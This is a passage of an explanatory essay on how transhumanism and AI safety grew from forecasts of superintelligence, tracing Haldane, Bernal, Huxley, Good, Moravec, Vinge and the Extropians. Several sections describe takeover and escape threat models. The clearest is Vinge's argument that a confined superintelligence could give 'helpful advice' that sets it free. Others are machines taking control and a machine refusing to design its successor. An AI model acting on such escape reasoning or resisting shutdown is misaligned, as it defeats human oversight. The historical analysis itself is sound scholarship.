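# Transhumanism and AI Safety: Their Common Origin in Forecasts of Superintelligence

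## What transhumanism and AI safety are

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. AI safety is a field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), especially from systems more capable than the people who run them. Many people pursue one of these aims without caring about the other. But both movements took their present form around the same forecast, that machines would one day exceed human intelligence, and for about two decades many of the same people belonged to both.

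The Oxford English Dictionary added "transhumanism" in 2008, defining it as a belief that the human race "can evolve beyond its current limitations", especially by science and technology (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *OED adds "transhumanism"*, 2008). Transhumanists call the means enhancement, which is raising human capacities above their normal range by drugs, genetics, implants or any other effective method. A drug that restores a patient's failing memory is medicine, but it would be an enhancement if it gave a healthy adult a better memory than anyone has ever had. Enough enhancement would produce a posthuman, a being descended or made from humans, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. One aim of transhumanists today is to slow or reverse ageing. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) reports that anti-ageing therapies and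 research into copying brains onto computers now receive more funding than ever before.

People in AI safety worry most about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. It could be a machine, an altered human or some mixture, though in practice the field focuses on machines. The field's central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, or goals that are good. These two definitions differ, since a system that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders would meet only the first. One current aim is to find out, before a company releases a model, whether the model would deceive its operators or resist their attempts to switch it off.

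### Transhumanism before the computer

Transhumanism is much older than AI safety. In February 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, and published it as *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1924). On the fourth page, Haldane asks whether the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was right to imagine engines that would take over one human activity after another and finally oust man "from the mastery of this planet". He mostly leaves the fear there. He told the Heretics that the centre of scientific interest had moved from physics and chemistry to biology, and that it might be somewhere else a generation later, which is roughly when engineers were building the first electronic computers.

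*Daedalus* became notorious for its discussion of ectogenesis, the growing of human embryos outside the womb. Haldane describes it through an imaginary essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future. In the essay, two scientists produce the first ectogenetic child in 1951, France produces 60,000 a year by 1968, and by the student's time women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of children in Britain. Because only a small, select group of men and women supplies the eggs and sperm, each generation composes more first-class music and commits fewer thefts than the last. It is unclear how much of this Haldane wanted. Speaking for himself, he called ectogenesis "neither impossible nor improbable" and thought that selective breeding might one day change human character as quickly as people change their institutions. He also hoped that family life would survive, and conceded that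 these were perhaps bad dreams.

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist who knew Haldane at Cambridge, thought this route too slow. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he reasoned that eugenics (the attempt to improve the human stock by influencing who has children) could at best bring out the full potential of the existing species. Altering the hereditary material would go further, but flesh and blood would still limit the result. He proposed surgery as a faster route. A person would begin in Haldane's ectogenetic factory, spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then leave it. Surgeons would put the brain in a short rigid cylinder, keep it alive with an artificial heart, lungs and gut, and wire its nerves to telescopes, microphones, radio equipment and mechanical limbs. The brain might last three hundred years, perhaps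 a thousand. Electrical links between brains would let several people share memories and, in time, function as one compound mind that outlived its members.

Early transhumanism drew on engineering as well as biology. Bernal relied on physiology and electrical engineering at least as much as on heredity. His scheme does not include a machine that thinks, because every device in it serves a living brain. He comes closest when he remarks that a synthetic part could replace a brain cell without breaking the continuity of consciousness. Later transhumanists took that idea much further with mind uploading, which means copying a particular brain in enough detail to run that mind as software.

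Bernal also considered what would happen to everyone else. He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of coming true, and guessed that perhaps a tenth of the world's population, scientists and those who thought like them, would split off from the rest. He thought science's need to recruit talent from the wider population and scientists' loyalty to their own kind might prevent the split, but he expected both to weaken with time. The transformed minority might then feel obliged "in self-defense" to reduce the numbers of the unaltered majority. If the minority had already moved into space, it might instead leave the Earth as "a human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know that anyone was observing them. AI safety researchers now share the worry that superior minds might crowd out or manage ordinary people, and it is central to their field, but the superior minds Bernal described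 in 1929 were former humans.

The name came later, from Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first Director-General of UNESCO. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, the historian Ingrid Dunér (2025) traces his use of it to a private note of 11 February 1951, though writers often date it to 1927 or 1957. In the note, Huxley borrowed "transhuman" from a play by T. S. Eliot and proposed "Transhumanism" for "the religion of the future". He used the word in public that April, in lectures in Washington. Before Huxley, the French engineer Jean Coutrot had written of *transhumanisme* in 1937 and the Canadian author W. D. Lighthall had used the English word in 1940, although Dunér knows of no evidence that Huxley took it from Lighthall.

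Most readers learned the word from *Transhumanism*, a short 1957 essay in which Huxley defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. The means he proposed seem mild compared with Bernal's: better education, more attractive towns, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to restrain population growth. Yet in the last paragraph he promises an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, so it isn't obvious that his transformed people would still be human in any ordinary sense. Huxley does not mention computers, though companies were already selling them by 1957.

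The age of transhumanism depends partly on whether one counts the organised movement or the ambition to remake the human species. Most scholars treat transhumanism as a product of the years after 1945 that drew on computing and AI, but Bell and Taillandier argue that it began in the 1920s. The reference site Critical Posthumanism records claims for still earlier forerunners, including the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov. The organised movement is certainly recent, and Dunér thinks it would probably have developed much as it did even if Huxley had never coined his term. The ambition is older and owed nothing to predictions about AI.

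### The eugenic ancestry

Transhumanism owed a good deal to eugenics, and Haldane, Bernal and Huxley all supported some form of it. In its most brutal forms, the eugenics movement led American states to forcibly sterilise some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and led Nazi Germany to murder people its officials judged inferior.

Haldane was also one of the movement's sharper critics. He mocked the "eugenic official" of other people's prophecies as a compound of policeman, priest and procurer, and accused those who imagined such a figure of knowing little about human nature. According to Bell and Taillandier, he held that mainstream eugenicists used obsolete biology to make class and racial inequality look natural, and he attacked Nazi racial science for encouraging bigotry. He still saw a smaller role for eugenics, which was to prevent the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent"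 and encourage people of exceptional ability to have children where that ability was known to be hereditary. He did not deny that significant physiological or mental differences existed between peoples, and he repeated old imperial rankings of them. He disagreed with the mainstream about evidence, scale and method, but accepted its premise that society had an interest in who was born.

Huxley similarly opposed Nazi race science and thought that rivalry between nations damaged human heredity, but he also described some African peoples as being in a "barbaric stage of culture". In the 1957 essay, he still called for "quality of people, not mere quantity". The idea outlasted his generation, and in 1973 the Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, proposed a World Child Center under the United Nations to "decrease the quantity and increase the quality of newborn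 life". According to Bell and Taillandier, he called it "primitive" to leave decisions about reproduction to individuals.

Most transhumanists since the 1980s have taken the opposite view and would leave enhancement to individuals, or to parents choosing for their children. Dunér considers this a real change and rejects the claim that transhumanism is simply the old eugenics, but she is wary of contrasting a coercive past too neatly with a free present. Huxley already dismissed state "eugenic policemen" as a travesty in the 1920s, and some of the arguments have barely changed. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived by donor insemination on eugenic grounds, because the child would embody their ideals. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher prominent in both transhumanism and AI safety, speculated that genetic enhancement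 might make it easier for some parents to love their children.

### From biology to computing

The move from state planning to private choice is part of a wider change. Bell and Taillandier follow three pairs of thinkers across the century: Haldane and Bernal between the wars, Huxley and FM-2030 during the Cold War, and Bostrom and Max More (a founder of the libertarian Extropians) after it. They find three shifts.

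| | Between the wars | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Mainly socialist | Mainly liberal, from social democrats to libertarians |
| Geographical centre | Britain | United States |
| Technologies | Biology, especially eugenics and genetic engineering | Biology together with computing and AI |

The political change is the easiest to see. Haldane and Bernal believed that humanity would have to abolish capitalism to remake itself, and Bernal looked to Soviet planning as a model. Huxley was a liberal and an anti-communist. More wanted markets to replace the state almost entirely, while Bostrom wanted governments to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones, but neither proposed abolishing capitalism. The geographical finding needs more caution, because Bell and Taillandier chose their six thinkers from Britain and the United States, which leaves out Fedorov's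 Russia, and because Bostrom ran an institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. American money and audiences became more important, but transhumanism also continued in Britain.

Computing enters their account with FM-2030, who expected computer networks to automate politics and the economy so thoroughly that everyone could take part in every decision and governments would become unnecessary. He also expected supercomputers to predict changes in the climate, and tiny computers in the body and brain to store information and link people to one another. His forecasts gave transhumanists a second technology alongside biology. These computers were not yet rivals to people, since they did what people wanted, like Bernal's mechanical limbs.

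As long as machines were only tools, what humans would become and what machines would do to them were separate questions, and Haldane could set the second aside to discuss embryos. The questions became linked for those who came to believe, as the statistician I. J. Good and later the novelist Vernor Vinge did, that machines would become more intelligent than the people who made them. A superintelligent machine might discover how to stop ageing or upload a brain, and so bring about within years what Haldane had expected to take generations. If it had the wrong goals, it might instead kill everyone, leaving nobody to become posthuman.

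Machines themselves could also take the place that transhumanists had reserved for improved people. The usual definition of transhumanism allows this, since transhumanists, in Dunér's wording, want "intelligent life" to evolve beyond its present human form, and such life need not be biological. According to Bell and Taillandier, Bostrom and his colleagues argued that people now living have a special obligation to bring about descendants of the highest moral capacity, whether posthumans or machines. Bostrom also made safety a condition of the project, because an AI catastrophe could end humanity's development before anyone had outgrown the human condition.

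The two questions merge only for someone who accepts the forecast of superintelligence. A person who expects machines to remain tools can still want a much longer life, and an engineer can work on alignment without any opinion about posthumans. This is one reason to doubt the critics who call the two movements a single ideology. People who accept the forecast have given four answers. Some would enhance people, or join their brains to computers, so that humans can keep up with AI. Some would keep AI under human control, and hold back its development where they cannot control it. Others want to make AI safe first and then use it to overcome people's biological limits. Some would accept machines as humanity's successors, even if no humans remain.

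## How AI researchers came to predict machines smarter than people

Haldane raised Samuel Butler's fear that machines would rule people in 1923, then turned to biology. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to invent the modern computer, returned to this fear in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In "Can Digital Computers Think?" he told listeners that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than they did. People might keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which he said people didn't worry about because they thought it would take millions of years. He thought machines would almost certainly overtake us within a thousand years, if they did so at all.

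In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing argued that once machines had begun to think, they would surpass people because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people would "have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Turing's tone makes it hard to know how much of this he meant. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the talks as satire aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing looked forward to machines that would make intellectual work routine and so spread power more widely. But Gonçalves also finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, and thinks he believed such machines were possible. That seems right, since people rarely repeat an argument for that long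 if they mean it only as a joke. Turing did not explain how machines would get from thinking at all to thinking better than anyone, and said only that it "would not take long".

### Outdoing the designer

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves. Many people thought this was impossible because a machine could do only what its designer built it to do. Ashby replied by comparing intelligence with physical power. Medieval engineers could have argued that no machine would ever give out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

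Ashby thought that intelligence could work similarly, because he took it to be a kind of selection. Producing ideas is easy compared with picking out the right one. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. But a person can do a little of the picking and leave the rest to something else. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green. He has chosen between two possibilities, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000. A designer could likewise specify what would count as a solution, connect a source of random variation, and let the machine reject possibilities until one fitted. Ashby had already built a small device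 of this kind, the Homeostat, which drew on about 300,000 random combinations of settings until its four needles came to rest in the middle.

This answers the objection, since the designer need not know the solution in advance, but it doesn't guarantee that a random search would finish in a reasonable time. Ashby also wanted to use such machines on society. He imagined asking for an organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. A society could meet all three conditions and still be terrible, because the specification doesn't protect anything the designer left out.

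Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed a checkers program in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The program's makers had chosen the factors it considered, such as the number of pieces lost, but the program adjusted the weight of each factor by studying past games. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that people already lacked fully effective control over such machines, even the ones they had made themselves.

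Wiener was more concerned about machines' speed than their intelligence. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps not until it has finished. If a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, the owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that generals had trained on war games might win a war on points even though the country did not survive. Decades before the field of AI alignment existed, Wiener came close to defining it when he wrote that if people cannot step in before the action is complete, they need to be certain that the machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

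Wiener also made a less convincing argument. He wrote that masters want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their duller Roman owners. But a slave has his own interests before he is enslaved, whereas a machine gets its goals from the people who build and train it. The comparison therefore works only if a capable machine would acquire aims that its makers never intended. His bottle factory argument doesn't depend on that assumption or on superintelligence, which Wiener was not predicting. He expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time.

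In the obituary *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had before. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam described a conversation about technology and ways of living in general and mentioned no thinking machines, although people often cite the obituary as the first forecast of the singularity.

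### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added the step that Turing left out. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) traced the idea to a book review he had published in 1951 and to an IBM report of June 1959 on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one equal to a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

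Good wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. He was not very worried about this. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet, decide to join together, and perhaps bring about world government. It is unclear how much control the United Nations would have over machines that could make such decisions themselves.

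Good also thought that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of an intelligence explosion would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might even find a way to break through the ceiling. The eugenic project of Haldane's generation survived into the 1960s as a fallback for AI, though he considered it "odds on" that nobody would need it.

His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), appeared three years later. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good gives few reasons for this. He says the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve the problems that microbes and men had created as well as the ones it caused itself. His central argument, a single paragraph two pages later, runs roughly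 as follows.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the gains would stay large from one generation to the next. (Good does not state this premise, but he needs it.)
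5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good argued for premise 1 in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation, and the best evidence for his claim is the earlier point about Newton, whose brain presumably took few extra resources to grow. But Newton was human, and Good needs a machine far beyond any human. Ashby had shown that nobody scores in that range on intelligence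 tests, so there is no example from which to estimate the cost.

The emptiness could mean that minds work poorly above a certain size. Good raised this possibility in a note to the 1962 essay, where he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can grow too large. He preferred the simpler explanation that a person with a much bigger head would be top-heavy. If he was right, the limit comes from the body and would not apply to machines.

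Premise 2 is true by definition, but step 3 is weaker than it looks. Good's machine only has to outperform any single person, whereas designing a modern computer takes a large community of engineers. One machine slightly better than the best engineer might add very little to what that community achieves. Good could reply that people would build many such machines, and that they would work together better than a human committee, whose members have to communicate through speech, which is slow. He also considered that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, in which case he thought people could let it improve itself by adding equipment a piece at a time.

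In step 6, Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it. But they could trust its answer only if they knew it was already honest and well disposed towards them, and knowing that would mean they had solved most of the problem. Good knew the outcome might be bad. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". He also mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant. Yet when he restates the argument in his conclusions, where he rates the machine more probable than not before the year 2000, he leaves out the proviso about control. Readers can find a reason to hurry in the paper's first sentence and a reason to work out control first in its proviso.

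### When self-improvement runs away

Most of the later argument has been about premise 4. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if each round of improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier. A simple equation shows how much is sufficient:

dI/dt = k·I^p

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent p determines how strongly it depends on the system's current intelligence. If p is 1, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if p is 0.5, about 1.4 times as fast.

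Suppose that I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so that the system initially improves at 10 per cent a year in every case. Each doubling then takes the following number of years.

| Intelligence rises from | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 1.25 |
| 8 to 16 | 23.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |

When p is 0.5, the system keeps improving, but each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before, and four doublings take 60 years. When p is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest, and every doubling takes the same time. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The periods 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on add up to ten years, when the equation gives an infinite value for I. No real machine could be infinitely intelligent, so something the equation omits, such as the supply of chips or electricity,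 would have to slow the process before then.

Any value of p above 1 eventually leads to a runaway, but it may take a long time. With the same k and a p of 1.1, the solution takes 100 years to reach infinity.

People dispute p because nobody has seen a machine go through many rounds of redesigning itself, and the indirect evidence conflicts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls the issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and sets out a case for low, middling and high returns. The argument for low returns is that most interesting problems in computer science take exponentially more computing power for a steady gain in performance, and that people make the easy discoveries first. Millions of artificial von Neumanns would then produce only a little more than one. The argument for middling returns is that the world economy has grown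 roughly exponentially for decades while intelligent people reinvested their discoveries. Yudkowsky attributes something like this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to speed economic growth until the world economy doubled in a month to a year.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for high returns. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He argues that an AI could do both, so its growth should be steeper than ours.

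It is hard to estimate p from this evidence. The economic record comes from minds that could not redesign themselves, so it may understate what an AI could do. Evolution improved brains through blind selection, so its speed is uncertain evidence of how quickly engineers could improve them. Yudkowsky admits that his short version of the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified".

A value of p also means little until someone specifies how I is measured. If a machine scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years on one test, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 on another, its growth is exponential by the first measure and linear by the second. For Good's purposes, the best measure is probably the amount of useful research a machine can do in a month, because that research helps build the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, avoids the equation and asks whether a given increase in a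 system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If it does, growth is exponential when each generation takes equally long to build, and runaway when cleverer machines also finish the work proportionately sooner.

The length of each round may therefore matter as much as the size of the gain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the same multiplication had come entirely from the immediate neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that an AI would behave like uranium, but an AI that could improve by rewriting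 its own software would have much shorter rounds than one that had to wait for a new chip factory.

### Dating the forecast by computer hardware

Good offered his dates as guesses. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate one in his book *Mind Children* (1988) by estimating how much computing the brain does and when a computer could match it. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) gives a short version of the calculation, adapted from the book.

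Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system. A million nerve fibres carry the retina's results to the brain, each sending about ten a second. Computer vision programs that did comparable work, such as detecting edges and motion, needed at least 100 instructions for each result. So the retina does the equivalent of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions a second. The whole brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only about 1,000 times as many neurons. Moravec chose to multiply by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the brain.

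The fastest commercial supercomputer of the time, the Cray 2, managed about a billion calculations per second, which was 10,000 times too slow to match the brain. A desktop computer was about a million times too slow. Moravec had plotted the price of computing back to the start of the century and found that it fell 1,000-fold every twenty years. At that rate, a personal computer would match the brain after two such periods, or about 2030. A supercomputer would take about 27 years, though Moravec put it at "a little over twenty".

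This method is attractive because large errors change the forecast by only a few years. At Moravec's rate, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the date less than seven years too early. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how he repeatedly revised his estimate. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got one trillion operations a second. In the 1980s he based his estimate on the retina and got ten trillion, and in the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead and got 100 trillion. By then the price of computing was also falling faster than before, and his date for a personal computer to match the brain stayed at about 2030.

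In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle reached a similar figure, between one and 100 trillion operations a second. His estimate supports Moravec's less than it seems to, because one of his main methods also starts from the retina. He estimated that the retina does ten times as much computation as Moravec had assumed, then multiplied by a smaller range of factors to get from the retina to the brain. If the retina is a poor guide to the rest of the brain, both estimates are wrong for the same reason.

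At a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. According to Vernor Vinge, a minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been less powerful than the brain by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate of hardware progress, closing that gap would take about 67 years.

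The method also estimates only when the hardware will be powerful enough. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought that computers were already powerful enough in the early 1970s and that the field needed ideas, or as he joked, two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the machines were far too slow, because they could not even process what a robot's cameras saw in real time. To turn his hardware estimate into a date for human-level AI, one has to assume that the programs would be ready at about the same time. Moravec expected roboticists to achieve this by following the path of animal evolution, adding one ability after another as computers grew more powerful. He thought they could take bigger steps than evolution had because they could copy its results.

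Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, but he did not want only to watch them. He complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to ultraintelligent machines describe their discoveries in "baby-talk". His complaint combined the transhumanist wish to live longer with the forecast of superintelligence, and in the same article he went on to consider how people might join the machines.

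### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. According to his list of works, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about "the Singularity" in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He made the full argument ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Relying largely on the trend in hardware, for which he cited Moravec, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

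He listed four ways in which it might happen:

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of Vinge's four routes is AI in the ordinary sense. Haldane had already described the biological route, and in 1929 Bernal had imagined people wired to machinery and to one another. By grouping all four together, Vinge treated enhancing people and building machines as alternative routes to the same event, the creation of something with greater than human intelligence, whatever it was made of. He noted that von Neumann seemed to mean only ordinary progress when he spoke of a singularity.

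Vinge took "singularity" to mean a point at which our models of the world stop working and we can no longer predict what comes next. He argued that superhuman minds would drive progress far faster than people do, just as people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. One contributor to the online debate that Hanson collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* thought this went too far. The contributor argued that even if we were like ants beside such minds, we might still predict simple things about them, for instance from the general principles of selection. The objection is fair, since Vinge himself went on to make several predictions about how superhuman minds would treat us.

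Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including its proviso, and complained that Good had not followed the argument through. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also did not think governments could prevent such a machine, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He gave little evidence for this, and the only ban he mentioned came from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

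The remaining option was to make the machine safe. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines, physically or with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in their homes, with limited contact with the outside world, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free. Two years for the prisoners would be about one minute for the masters.

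Vinge called this only weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running faster. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight in a thousand years, and our minds might be similarly limited compared with a strongly superhuman one.

The thought experiment shows that the prisoner has ample time to plan, but not that the masters would act on advice they couldn't check. If they accepted only answers they could verify, such as mathematical proofs, they would be safer but would get much less out of the machine.

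Vinge made a similar point about building rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that may not harm people. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. He did not argue that such rules were impossible, so his case against them assumes that safety greatly reduces ability and that no authority could make everyone accept that loss. He was sorry to give up the idea, because a willing servant with a thousand times one's own abilities could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over. He added that one of his wishes might be to become such a being himself.

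Vinge had argued that people could neither prevent superintelligence nor keep it locked up, but he thought they could still influence how it began. He compared its start to that of an avalanche, since small things set off even the largest one. People have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", he wrote, although it might not be clear which push was the right one. AI safety researchers later took up this idea when they tried to give a machine good goals before it became too powerful to correct.

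People could also become superhuman themselves, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. Ashby had used almost the same phrase for a machine separate from its designer, but Vinge meant improvements to people, or to people and computers working together. Good had expected such partnerships to do the best intellectual work until the first ultraintelligent machine arrived, and Vinge thought the partnerships might become superhuman first. He argued that building on the human mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and making one from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of development. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

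Some of the projects he proposed were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, or finding better ways for groups to work together over a network. Others involved the nervous system. He thought a link carrying only 100 bits a second into the brain would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes with great precision, and adding a new channel to an adult brain would be harder still. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes. He did not want AI funding cut, and expected AI research and these projects to help each other.

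Vinge admitted that he had hoped to find "some clearly safer approaches" in amplifying human intelligence and had failed. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge argued that millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, so a person with superhuman abilities could be very dangerous. A being built from scratch might possibly be kinder. He thought even a more equal version, in which the internet and all its users become superintelligent together, could be a nightmare. He was sure only that amplification might give people more options.

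His doubt seems justified, though it does not favour AI. We know roughly what human motives are, and they include affection and loyalty as well as aggression. A machine built from scratch need not have any of these, and Vinge says only that it might "possibly" be kinder. Which route is safer depends on whether engineers can reliably choose a machine's motives, and he gives no reason to think that they can.

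The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, because their memory of where they came from would temper any injustice they committed. Those who stayed as they were could hope for kind treatment, and perhaps for the illusion of being "masters of godlike slaves". This resembles Bernal's human zoo, whose inhabitants do not know they are in one. Vinge also thought that a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so transformed people who wanted to live much longer would have to keep growing. He wondered what fellow feeling such a being could have for the person it had once been.

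## The people and organisations the two movements shared, 1988–2014

When Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence in 1993, the people most likely to believe him already had a magazine, two institutes and a mailing list. K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant machinery that builds things atom by atom. Drexler also had a plan for confining superhumanly intelligent machines, which Vinge rejected. In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy*, named after their word for the opposite of entropy. The Extropians mailing list followed in 1991, and More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.

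In the mid-1990s many people first came across transhumanism on this list. Its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student of neuroscience. Nick Bostrom also wrote to it, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 17 in the autumn of 1996. Yudkowsky's messages from that year survive in a copy generated in November 2002. Archives of the early years are incomplete, so if they don't mention a particular danger, someone on the list may still have raised it.

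### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Max More called his form of transhumanism extropianism and gave it five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order, the political principle, is order that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone in charge, as prices do in a market. An Extropian who believed in it would want governments to leave enhancement alone, and would have little reason to trust them with AI either.

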